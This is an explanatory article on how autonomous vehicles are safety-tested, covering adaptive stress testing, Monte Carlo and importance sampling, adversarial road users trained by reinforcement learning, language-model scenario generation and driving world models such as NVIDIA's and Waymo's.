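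Moving after a stop can be more dangerous than staying put. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, but then it lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was. To choose between stopping, creeping forward and pulling over, a vehicle needs to understand part of the situation it has failed to recognise. The shuttle can safely wait in front of the marquee on a quiet street, but if the canvas blew across its windscreen on a railway crossing, it would have to keep going.

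## Searching simulations for unknown failures

Simulators let engineers search for failures that no catalogue lists by putting a vehicle through millions of drives without endangering anyone, but nearly all of those drives will be uneventful. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Driving has so many variables, and dangerous combinations of them are so rare, that most data contain very little information about danger. Improving the vehicle makes the problem worse, because failures become even rarer.

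The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the traffic, weather and sensor errors at random, with realistic frequencies, and counts the failures. If the vehicle fails with probability P per run, n runs produce about nP failures. The relative standard error, which is the typical error of the estimate as a share of the true value, is

√((1 − P) / (nP)) ≈ 1 / √(nP)

Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, that means about 100 million runs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), each simulated run of a self-driving truck took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take about 150 years on one machine or eight weeks on a thousand, and engineers might have to repeat them after every major software update.

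Liu and Feng add that dangerous events need not have a long-tailed distribution to cause the difficulty, because rarity alone causes it. This is true of the amount of testing needed to estimate a failure rate. But the shape of the distribution matters a great deal for repairing failures, as the earlier example of Fleets A and B showed.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

A search for failures succeeds if it finds a crash that engineers can study and fix. It can use any method, including simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. To estimate the failure rate, engineers must know exactly how much more often the simulation produces these situations and correct for the difference.

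People often confuse these aims. In Warner and colleagues' simulations, one search method caused a collision in 94.6% of its runs, while 2,000 random runs with the same truck produced none. The 94.6% measures how effective the search is at causing crashes. Only the random runs are evidence of how often the truck fails, and by the rule of three they support an upper bound of 0.15% on its collision rate under the simulated conditions.

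### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, one of the best-known search methods, grew out of work on aircraft. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are on a collision course. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of it while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. Near-collisions were so rare that random simulation was a poor way to find them.

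In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the moves of other road users. Each of its choices is a disturbance, x. The algorithm chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances by one step to a new state s, and this continues until the run ends. The algorithm receives these rewards:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
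- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of that disturbance in that state

The distance d makes a near miss score better than a wide miss, so the algorithm can improve before it has caused a failure. The logarithms add up to the log of the product of the probabilities, so the most probable path to a failure gets the highest total if the bonus is large enough. Without the probabilities, the search would be too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle at the last moment.

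Suppose the shuttle's position sensor has normally distributed errors, and a collision can result either from one error of five standard deviations followed by two of zero, or from three errors of two standard deviations. Ignoring a shared constant, the log-likelihood is −5²/2 = −12.5 for the first sequence and 3 × (−2²/2) = −6 for the second. The second is about 665 times as probable, so the algorithm will rank it higher. This calculation assumes, as Lee and colleagues do, that disturbances at different moments are independent. If low sun caused the same error for several seconds, the method would greatly underestimate that sequence's probability.

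To find the best path, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a technique also used in programs that play Go. The algorithm builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbance. It follows promising branches from the start, adds a new one, and completes the run with random choices. It then uses the total reward to update its estimate Q for each branch it followed. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest value of

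Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x))

where N(s) counts visits to the fork, N(s, x) counts visits to that branch, and c is a constant. The square root is large for branches with few visits, so the algorithm does not settle too early on the first one that looks good.

The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so they let the algorithm choose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the algorithm could return to any point in the tree by replaying them. The method therefore works on software that a company will not open to outsiders.

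### What the search found in ACAS X

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The tree search found such near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none when Lee and colleagues gave it the same amount of computing time. In a typical case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react. A pilot who had been told to climb then did so from below the other aircraft. The search may have missed near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, or there may have been none to find.

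With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. In several of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from each other and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the algorithm when one system failed and the other did not. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS failed. Developers could compare an old and a new software release in the same way. Such a comparison might have caught a regression like Waymo's school-bus fault, if the simulator included school buses and the rules for them.

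The failure rates came from ordinary simulation on a huge scale, not from the counts of 10 and 22. In one set of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X.

### A commercial truck

For years, researchers demonstrated stress testing for road vehicles mostly on simple driving models. Warner and colleagues tried it on the planning software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the work. In their scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway while the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. For a car 50 metres ahead, a typical error was 2 metres lengthways and about 20 cm sideways. The researchers treat these figures as the worst that a safety specification would allow, not as a description of a real sensor. A sensor that meets the specification should therefore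 do no worse, provided its errors follow a similar pattern.

One study compared stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. That method starts with 500 random sequences of errors and keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the car. It uses these to train a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. The model then produces another 500 sequences. The process repeats, and the sequences become more dangerous each time.

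| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

These figures leave out 1,000 training runs for each search. Stress testing needed a fraction of the runs to find collisions, but the collisions were less probable and nearly all followed the same pattern, a problem called mode collapse. An engineer who has 284 versions of one crash learns about only one weakness in the system. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and involved errors about as likely as those in ordinary random runs.

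The planner could have avoided only five of those nine. In the other four, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to avoid the car, which was beyond its ability.

The success of a search also depends on its settings. In preliminary trials of stress testing, a learning rate of 0.0001 produced collisions in 96% of runs, while 0.001 produced them in 3%. If a company's search finds no failures, the vehicle may be safe or the search may be badly tuned. A company reporting such a result should first show that its search can find a fault that engineers have planted.

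Warner and colleagues looked for what the collisions had in common using principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. They sorted the stress-testing failures into three typical sequences of errors, and replaying these caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained search also caused a collision in all 200 runs with the cut-in distance changed by 5 metres, so the weakness is not limited to one starting position. However, every test involved a cut-in.

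### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios and improves it by mutation and selection. Because it needs no probabilities, it is simple to set up but does not distinguish likely failures from absurd ones.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for failures in the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They read the planner's code to find which driving situations can follow each other, such as following a lane and then turning right at traffic lights. Starting from each sequence, their program changed what the other vehicles did, ran the new versions in a simulator, and scored them by how close Apollo came to colliding, getting stuck or failing to reach its destination. It kept the highest-scoring versions and changed them again.

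In 20,635 tests, the program found 520 hazardous behaviours, about one in 40. The researchers traced these by hand to only 15 root causes, so a raw count of failures is a poor guide to the number of faults. They patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared, which is strong evidence that the faults were in the planner and not in the simulation.

The search left much of the planner untested. It used 30 of the 80 transitions between situations that the researchers had found in the code, partly because the simulator's maps lacked some of the necessary information. It left out parking and yield signs, among other situations. The tests ran 84% of the planner's functions but reached only 63% of the possible outcomes of its decisions.

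Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a less dangerous scenario so that the search does not get stuck near the first danger it finds. The search tested Apollo in scenarios reconstructed from Chinese crash records. It covered 97% of the versions that led to a crash and 92% of those that led to a near-crash, and did better overall than random testing or a genetic algorithm. Such percentages can be calculated only when the total is known, so they measure how thoroughly a search covers scenarios that somebody has already described.

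Searches of this kind work best when a small change to a dangerous scenario produces another dangerous one, and when a system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that most did not behave this consistently. An autopilot might brake in time when a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, but try to overtake and crash when the car cuts in 20 metres ahead. A search that keeps reducing the gap would miss that failure.

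### Adversarial road users

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, can also control entire vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues had a network drive the eight cars nearest to the vehicle under test on a simulated three-lane highway. Ten times a second, the network chose one of 33 actions for each car (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration), so there were about 1.4 trillion possible combinations at every step. The network received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

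Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this task. The network learns by estimating how a small change to its parameters would affect the reward, but nearly all the steps it learned from had nothing to do with a crash and added only noise to the estimate. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that if one step in 10^r is critical, the variance of the estimate is at least 10^r times as large when the network learns from all the steps as when it learns from the critical ones alone.

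Feng and colleagues therefore removed every step in which a crash was not possible within a short time, such as a second, and joined up the rest. This method, which they call dense reinforcement learning, discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes. In one crash, three cars boxed the vehicle in. In another, a car cut in and made the vehicle brake, which 2.8 seconds later allowed a car behind to change lanes and cause a crash. An engineer listing scenarios by hand might well overlook such a delayed effect.

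Three drivers rarely work together to cause a crash, however, and the reward did not reflect this. The crashes show what can go wrong, but to judge how much they matter, the researchers needed to know how likely such behaviour is in real traffic.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate a failure rate from a simulation that exaggerates danger. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), so the estimate from n runs is

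P ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. A crash that the simulation makes 1,000 times as common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The altered simulation might produce the one-in-a-million failure once in 100 runs. In the ideal case, it makes every version of the failure more likely by the same factor, so each failure has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 runs there will be about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%, the same as after 100 million random runs.

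The ideal case requires engineers to know in advance where the failures are. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of failure and the search has found only one. The altered simulation produces the known kind once in 100 runs and leaves the other at its natural rate of one in two million. In 10,000 runs, the unknown kind has a 99.5% chance of never appearing. The estimate will then be about one in two million, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, an unknown failure appears with a weight of nearly 1, and the estimate jumps to about one in 10,000, 100 times too high.

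This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q(x) is above zero for every possible failure. But a company runs the test once, and will most probably get a figure that is precise but too low. Mode collapse is therefore a more serious problem for this estimate than for finding failures, since a search that keeps producing one kind of crash is likely to neglect others.

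*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) later proposed an estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual margin of error is reliable only when there are very many. Guarantees of this type generally depend on how large the weights can get. In the example with an unknown kind of failure, the largest weight is close to 1, so a valid guaranteed margin after 10,000 runs would be very wide.

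Weights vary more on long drives, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q at every step. If each step raises the average squared weight by 10%, a hundred steps multiply it by about 13,800. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced this problem by altering the traffic only occasionally. When the other cars behave naturally, the ratio is 1 and adds no variation.

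Liu and Feng (2022), in a longer version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe another approach that uses no weights. Importance splitting, also called subset simulation, divides a rare failure into stages. Engineers might define six levels of danger, from a gap of ten metres down to contact, so that a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next. They copy the runs that reach each level, let the copies develop separately, and multiply the six fractions to get a failure probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs give an error of 10%.

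Splitting needs a measure of danger that rises before a failure occurs. The gap to the next car works for a cut-in, but it would not warn of a shuttle driving over canvas it has misclassified as road. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted industry practitioners, reports that they already use subset simulation and similar techniques, and that scenarios with many variables are a key limitation.

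### The speed-up from dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues used dense reinforcement learning to estimate how often failures occur as well as to find them. In this version, all the background cars normally behave as in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one selected car will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Training penalized the network for crashes with large weights, which taught it to produce crashes more often when they are more probable in real traffic.

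On a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests in altered traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Measuring the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million tests of 400 metres each in natural traffic and about 91,000 in altered traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. If all crashes had had equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so uneven weights increased the number of tests needed about tenfold. For trips of 25 km, the speed-up was about 940-fold.

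The researchers also drove a real car, running the open-source system Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They estimated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track, about 100,000 times as many.

These speed-ups exclude the simulations used to train the traffic. That is reasonable if one trained environment can be used to test many vehicles, and the highway environment did work for a second driving model without retraining. But when the network collected its training data with the policy it was trying to improve, the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate, so the researchers kept the data-collecting policy fixed.

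All the weights depend on p(x), the model of natural traffic. If it makes dangerous cut-ins half as common as they are on the road, the estimate for crashes caused by cut-ins will be half what it should be, however many tests the engineers run. The same research group therefore built a more realistic traffic model, described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, which reproduces the rates, types and severity of human crashes. That paper warns that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle. If drivers learn that robotaxis always give way, they may cut in more often, and recordings of ordinary traffic won't include this behavior.

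In their 2024 article, Liu and Feng call dense learning a significant step but not a solution. They write that importance sampling can still be severely inefficient in complex scenarios, and that many methods are limited to short scenes with few moving objects.

### Crashes that the vehicle could have avoided

Li and colleagues object that many searches for critical scenarios create situations that no vehicle could handle. Crashes in those situations teach engineers little about their software. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for crashes that were physically avoidable, but only barely, so a better driving system would have escaped them.

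Their method trains an adversarial car with two scores, which it calculates at every step. A small network estimates the risk that the vehicle under test will crash, and a formula from mechanics estimates whether it could still avoid doing so. For two vehicles approaching head-on, the shortest distance in which both can stop is

v₁² / (2a₁) + v₂² / (2a₂)

where v is the speed and a the maximum braking of each. At 15 m/s each and 7.5 m/s² of braking, this comes to 30 metres. If the gap is smaller, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, so the formula also estimates whether steering could. While a crash remains avoidable, the adversarial car learns to increase the risk. When it becomes unavoidable, or is about to, the car learns to back off. During training, the researchers vary how close to the limit the car may go, so that it does not always produce the same extreme manoeuvre.

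The formula assumes that vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as physics allows, so it can count a collision as "avoidable" when a real vehicle could not have avoided it. The EU's cut-in rule does allow time for the brakes to take effect, but a human driver would need much longer.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on eight types of scenario, including lane changes, obstacles and unprotected left turns, with three driving controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The controllers crashed in 89.3% of runs on average, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method, ChatScene. The rate was 99% for lane changes and 79% for negotiating a crossing, where ChatScene reached 86%. These rates are less alarming than they look because the controllers did not know how far away other vehicles were, which makes frequent crashes likely. They received only four numbers: the distance to the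 next point on the route, the speed, the rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front.

A tougher test used other driving systems. The researchers generated 100 left-turn scenarios against the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator and replayed them on seven systems. They compared the results with those of KING, an earlier method:

| Driving system | Collisions with ScenePilot | Collisions with KING |
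|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 11% | 9% |
| AIM-BEV (learned planner with simulator data) | 15% | 0% |
| TransFuser (learned planner with raw sensor data) | 16% | 4% |
| BehaviorAgent (hand-written rules) | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 (reinforcement learning) | 57% | 20% |
| SAC (reinforcement learning) | 79% | 60% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 88% | 96% |
| Average | 49% | 38% |

The average combines very different crash rates. The autopilot and the two learned planners crashed in 14% of runs, and the other four systems crashed in 75%. ScenePilot still caused about three times as many crashes as KING in the three better systems, so the improvement is real. But those systems avoided a crash in most of its scenarios, and a commercial system would probably crash even less often.

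The scenarios were also useful for training. After the researchers retrained one controller on scenarios from eight routes, its crash rate on two other routes fell from 85% to 7%, compared with 13% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. The test routes were new, but the types of scenario were the same, so this is evidence that the controller learned to handle a familiar kind of danger in a new place. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed routes limit the variety of their scenarios, which differ mostly in the few seconds around the encounter.

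### What the simulator can express

A search can find only the failures that its simulator can produce. In Warner and colleagues' study, the only disturbance was an error in the position of a car. Kim and colleagues chose from 32 types of vehicle behaviour. Feng and colleagues refer to a six-layer model of driving, but they mainly varied two layers, road geometry and moving objects. They left out others, including weather and temporary changes to the road.

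Within these limits, a search can still find something nobody had imagined. The scenario in which a car cut in and caused a crash 2.8 seconds later consisted of ordinary lane changes and braking. Under the ISO scheme, an unknown combination of familiar parts belongs to area 3, just as a flying tent does. A computer can try far more of these combinations than a team of engineers can.

Searching over perception errors goes a little further, because it can represent an object's effect without simulating the object. A simulator with no canvas in it can still delete an obstacle from the shuttle's view for three seconds, as canvas, glare or a dirty lens might. Engineers can then check whether the shuttle recovers when the obstacle reappears. But the permitted errors have to include missing obstacles, and a search that only shifts a car's position leaves them out. If the hazard is the pole under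 the canvas, the simulation also has to include a pole for the shuttle to hit.

An estimate of the failure rate has the same gap. Suppose importance sampling gives one failure per million runs, accurate to 10%. In the earlier Good-Turing example, a system that failed in 30% of new situations would have 36 such failures per million encounters. If each run represents one encounter, the risk the simulator omits is 36 times the risk it measures. More runs will not reduce the omitted risk, because p(x) is zero for any situation the simulator cannot represent.

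Engineers could add loose canvas to the simulator, with rules for how it moves in the wind. A search might then find that the shuttle stops while the canvas flaps but drives on during a lull, when the canvas lies flat over the pole. Somebody still has to think of adding the canvas, and developers have begun using language models and world models to suggest such additions.

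## Inventing hazards with language models and world models

Generative models can do some of the work of adding hazards, such as loose canvas, to a simulator. A language model can propose events and write the simulator code for them. A world model, which learns mostly from video, can generate what the car's sensors would pick up as a scene develops, including objects nobody has modelled by hand.

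Language models and world models could each make up for what the other lacks. Within seconds, a language model can suggest a hazard such as a marquee in a gale, but a simulator that contains only cars, trucks and pedestrians cannot show it. A world model probably can, but only after somebody asks for it.

### From a crash report to a running test

On a cloudy day, the driver of a Chevrolet Monte Carlo reportedly fell asleep on a two-lane American road, drifted over the centre line and hit an oncoming Volkswagen Beetle. This is case 128697 in a collection of detailed crash reports kept by NHTSA. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, turn such reports into simulations in four steps:

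1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the written summary, the police sketch and the relevant traffic rules. It fills in a structured form that covers the environment (cloudy, daytime), the road (straight, two-way, broken line), the vehicles and their relative positions, and the rules that somebody breaks.
2. The model checks each entry against the report and corrects any that the report does not support.
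3. A conventional program copies the entries into a template written in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. "Cloudy" and "daytime" become a preset for a cloudy noon, and the road becomes a stretch of a particular map in the CARLA simulator.
4. CARLA runs the scene in closed loop, with Autoware driving one of the cars, while a monitor checks 11 Californian traffic rules.

The intermediate form is there because language models often make errors or invent details when they write simulator code directly. Safa and colleagues compared the completed forms with handwritten ones for 50 crashes. All the entries on environment and roads were correct, as were 97% of those on vehicles and 98% of those on rules. The mistakes came mainly from ambiguous arrows in the sketches and vague legal wording. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

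The template also varies the crash. The summary of case 128697 gives no speeds, so the program uses its default of 10 m/s (36 km/h), which it can vary between 8 and 12 m/s. These speeds are probably too low for a collision that spun the Beetle through 170 degrees and sent its driver to hospital by helicopter. A plausible default can thus replace a fact that made the original crash dangerous.

Safa and colleagues generated 2,000 variants of each scenario and report that these consistently produced the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane. This is weak evidence about Autoware, because it is unclear which car broke the rules. In case 128697, the sleeping driver crossed the line. If the scripted car does the same in simulation, the reconstruction is faithful, but the result does not show how well the tested car responded.

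The form lists two vehicle types, car and truck. Its instructions let the language model add an entry when none fits, so the model could write "marquee". CARLA would still need an object to put on the road.

### SCENGE: a threat and its accomplices

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to invent hazards rather than taking them from crash reports. Its system, SCENGE, starts from a harmless description, such as a car driving across a corner, and looks up related entries in a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 typical pre-crash situations. The language model then adds one road user who breaks the rules in a plausible and dangerous way, such as a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked truck. It specifies the road user's type, starting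 position and actions, which a Scenic template turns into a CARLA scene.

SCENGE's second stage changes the surrounding traffic. CARLA adds ten cars that drive normally, and SCENGE records their paths. It picks the four cars whose movements matter most to the tested car and the threat, then adjusts 60% of each path in small steps. The adjusted cars should crowd the tested car, move smoothly and block its view of the threat. For the last of these aims, SCENGE reduces the background car's distance from the line of sight:

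distance = |(c − e) × (a − e)| / |a − e|

Here e, a and c are the positions of the tested car, the threat and the background car, and the cross product of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the tested car and 4 metres to the side, and the background car is 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the same side. The distance is |10 × 4 − 3 × 20| / √(20² + 4²), or 0.98 metres. Moving the background car a metre sideways would put it directly between the tested car and the pedestrian.

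In 800 scenarios, three controllers trained by reinforcement learning crashed 82.0% of the time on average. The 31.96% gain that Liu and colleagues advertise is the difference in percentage points from the mean of five earlier methods. The best of those, ChatScene, also uses a language model and reached 75.1%, about 7 points less. Removing any one part of the library lowered the crash rate by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. Adjusting six cars instead of four also lowered the rate, to 78.1%, perhaps because the obvious chaos made the controllers more cautious.

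Controllers of this kind crash easily, as the ScenePilot results showed. LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive from camera images, lidar and written instructions, is a more demanding test:

| Setting | Route completed | Infraction score (1 is best) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive | 92.2% | 0.97 | 87.7 ± 2.4 |
| One adversary | 92.9% | 0.90 | 83.7 ± 4.7 |
| Adversary and altered traffic | 89.9% | 0.89 | 80.4 ± 5.5 |

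The driving score combines the other two measures. With one adversary, LMDrive completed as much of its route as before but committed more infractions. When the traffic was also altered, its score fell another 3.3 points, mostly because it completed less of the route. That drop is smaller than the spread of either result, so it is weak evidence that the second stage has any further effect on LMDrive. The total fall of 7.3 points is more convincing, but it is modest given that the same method made the simpler controllers crash in four out of five runs.

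The researchers also staged two of the scenarios on a closed road with a real automated vehicle, which they do not identify. Even at limited speed, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction in 11 of 15 runs, and failed to avoid the path of an accelerating scooter in 9 of 15 left turns. These dangers are real but familiar, since driving instructors have long warned about pedestrians behind parked trucks. The library of rules and crash types stops the language model from proposing absurd scenarios, but also keeps it close to familiar ones. SCENGE mainly contributes combinations, such as positions for four other cars that make a familiar hazard hard to escape.

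People can supply stranger events themselves. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types, each with one to eight simulated road users that follow written instructions. Some test decisions that a collision count would miss, such as whether to honk or how to obey a traffic officer, the kind of situation that led to one of Waymo's November recalls. But people designed the road users by hand, so the collection is limited to what they thought of.

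### RCG: learning what dangerous driving looks like

Generated hazards can easily become unrealistic. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that language models can produce scenarios in valid code that describe implausible events. Methods that adjust another car's path have a similar weakness, because a score that rewards near-collisions favours cars that suddenly drive at the vehicle under test. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) use footage of actual crashes to correct this in *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding).

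The researchers started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and kept 144 crashes, discarding videos with poor images, too little lead-up or an unavoidable collision. Existing vision software detected and tracked the road users and estimated their distances to produce approximate paths for 385 of them. They then labelled each manoeuvre by hand as safe, neutral or unsafe. Braking to soften a collision counts as safe, even though the crash still happens.

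Since 385 paths are too few to train a large network, Stoler and colleagues first trained one on Waymo's public collection of everyday driving. They labelled this data automatically with

d = R(actual) − R(passive)

where R(actual) is a risk score for what the road user did, and R(passive) is the score if it had simply continued in its lane at the same speed. If d is well above zero, the behaviour made matters worse and counts as unsafe. The network converts each path into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training moves paths with the same label closer together. The crash footage then refined this arrangement.

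To create a test, RCG takes a recorded scene and uses a prediction model to generate 32 candidate paths for one other car. It keeps the six that come closest to the tested vehicle, then chooses the one whose embedding is closest to known examples of unsafe driving. This selection step can replace the handwritten scores in two earlier generators, CAT and SEAL.

Stoler and colleagues trained simulated drivers against each generator and tested them in seven settings, two with unaltered traffic and five with adversaries. The averages were:

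| Outcome | CAT | CAT with RCG | SEAL | SEAL with RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 36.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Left the road | 34.7% | 31.0% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| Crash | 28.5% | 28.6% | 31.3% | 30.7% |

The researchers report a relative improvement of 9.2%, which amounts to between 3 and 4 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from drivers leaving the road less often, while the crash rate barely changed. A likely explanation is that drivers trained against exaggerated attacks learn to swerve too hard. In one of the paper's examples, the driver trained with SEAL alone overreacts to a merging car and hits another vehicle, while the one trained with RCG avoids both.

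These are poor drivers, and even the best completed only 55.5% of ordinary scenes. Results in single settings also varied by several points between training runs, though RCG did at least as well as the generator it modified in all seven settings. The best evidence for using real crashes is that the SEAL version averaged 38.4% without the crash footage, slightly worse than ordinary SEAL, but did better than ordinary SEAL with footage of only 144 crashes.

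Like SCENGE, RCG changes how familiar road users move. It takes its candidate paths from a model of ordinary traffic, so it won't add an unfamiliar object, such as canvas, to the road.

### How a driving world model works

A world model can add new objects because it generates the sensor data itself. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a camera-only model from the chipmaker NVIDIA does this. NVIDIA has since renamed the model Cosmos-Dreams, according to *Patronus* (2026).

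Training begins with a large and varied collection of video that has nothing to do with one company's cars. The computer mixes each clip x with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the clip is clean, and at t = 1 only noise is left. The network receives the mixture and has to predict ε − x, the direction from the clip to the noise. To predict this well, it has to learn regularities, such as how wet roads reflect headlights or how people's legs move when they walk. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and move step by step in the opposite direction to produce a new video.

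NVIDIA then adapted the network with about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The network learned how scenes look from cameras mounted on a car and how to keep several views consistent. It also learned to follow three inputs: a first image, a text description of conditions such as weather and light, and a simplified drawing with lines for lanes and boxes for road users.

An ordinary video generator produces a whole clip at once, so early frames can depend on later ones. That is no use in a closed-loop test, where the later frames depend on what the car does next. NVIDIA therefore retrained the network to build a video in order, so that each frame depends only on the earlier ones:

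p(x¹, …, xᵀ) = p(x¹) p(x² | x¹) … p(xᵀ | x¹, …, xᵀ⁻¹)

Small errors can accumulate when a model keeps building on its own output. To limit this, the last stage of training has the network continue from frames it generated itself, including any flaws in them.

During a test, the driving system uses the latest camera images to choose a path. A conventional simulator moves the car along that path, moves the other road users and draws the new scene as lines and boxes. OmniDreams, the world model, turns this drawing into the next camera images, and the cycle repeats.

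The version with four cameras generates 16 frames at a time, or 0.53 seconds of video, and in NVIDIA's tests the driving system could change its plan only once per batch. A car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres in that time, so the set-up is unsuitable for measuring split-second reactions. Image quality also declines during a run, so a hazard that appears late is shown in less realistic video. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video, where lower is better, the score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

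### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model built on Genie 3, a general world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. Genie 4 has since succeeded Genie 3. Waymo argues that building on Genie 3 lets its model simulate situations its fleet has not recorded. Ordinary video does not measure distances, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar readings that match the camera images.

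Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. One is to change the Waymo car's driving actions. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and see what might have happened if it had gone ahead. In a simulator that reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions, the images break up when the car moves to places from which no camera recorded the scene. A generative model can fill in the missing views.

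Engineers use scene layout to alter the roads, traffic signals and behaviour of other road users. They use language to change the weather or time of day, or to describe an entirely new scene. Language is the most flexible control, and it also leaves the most for the model to fill in. For example, a sentence about a truck across the road does not specify the truck's weight, its exact angle or what the driver behind it will do.

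The model can also convert a video from a phone or dashcam into a simulation of what the Waymo car's cameras and lidar would have picked up. Waymo shows this with drives in Norway, Death Valley and Arches National Park in Utah, and considers it the most realistic method because it starts from real footage. It could be valuable for rare hazards, such as a marquee on the road, that a fleet may never meet but someone with a dashcam may have filmed. However, a single forward-facing camera does not record what was beside or behind the car, and the model has to infer those views and all the lidar distances.

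Most of Waymo's examples fall into three groups. The first is extreme weather and disasters, including a tornado, a fire, snow on a palm-lined street, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The second is dangerous traffic, such as a car driving into tree branches, a load of furniture about to fall, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The third is unusual encounters, with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a tumbleweed as big as a car.

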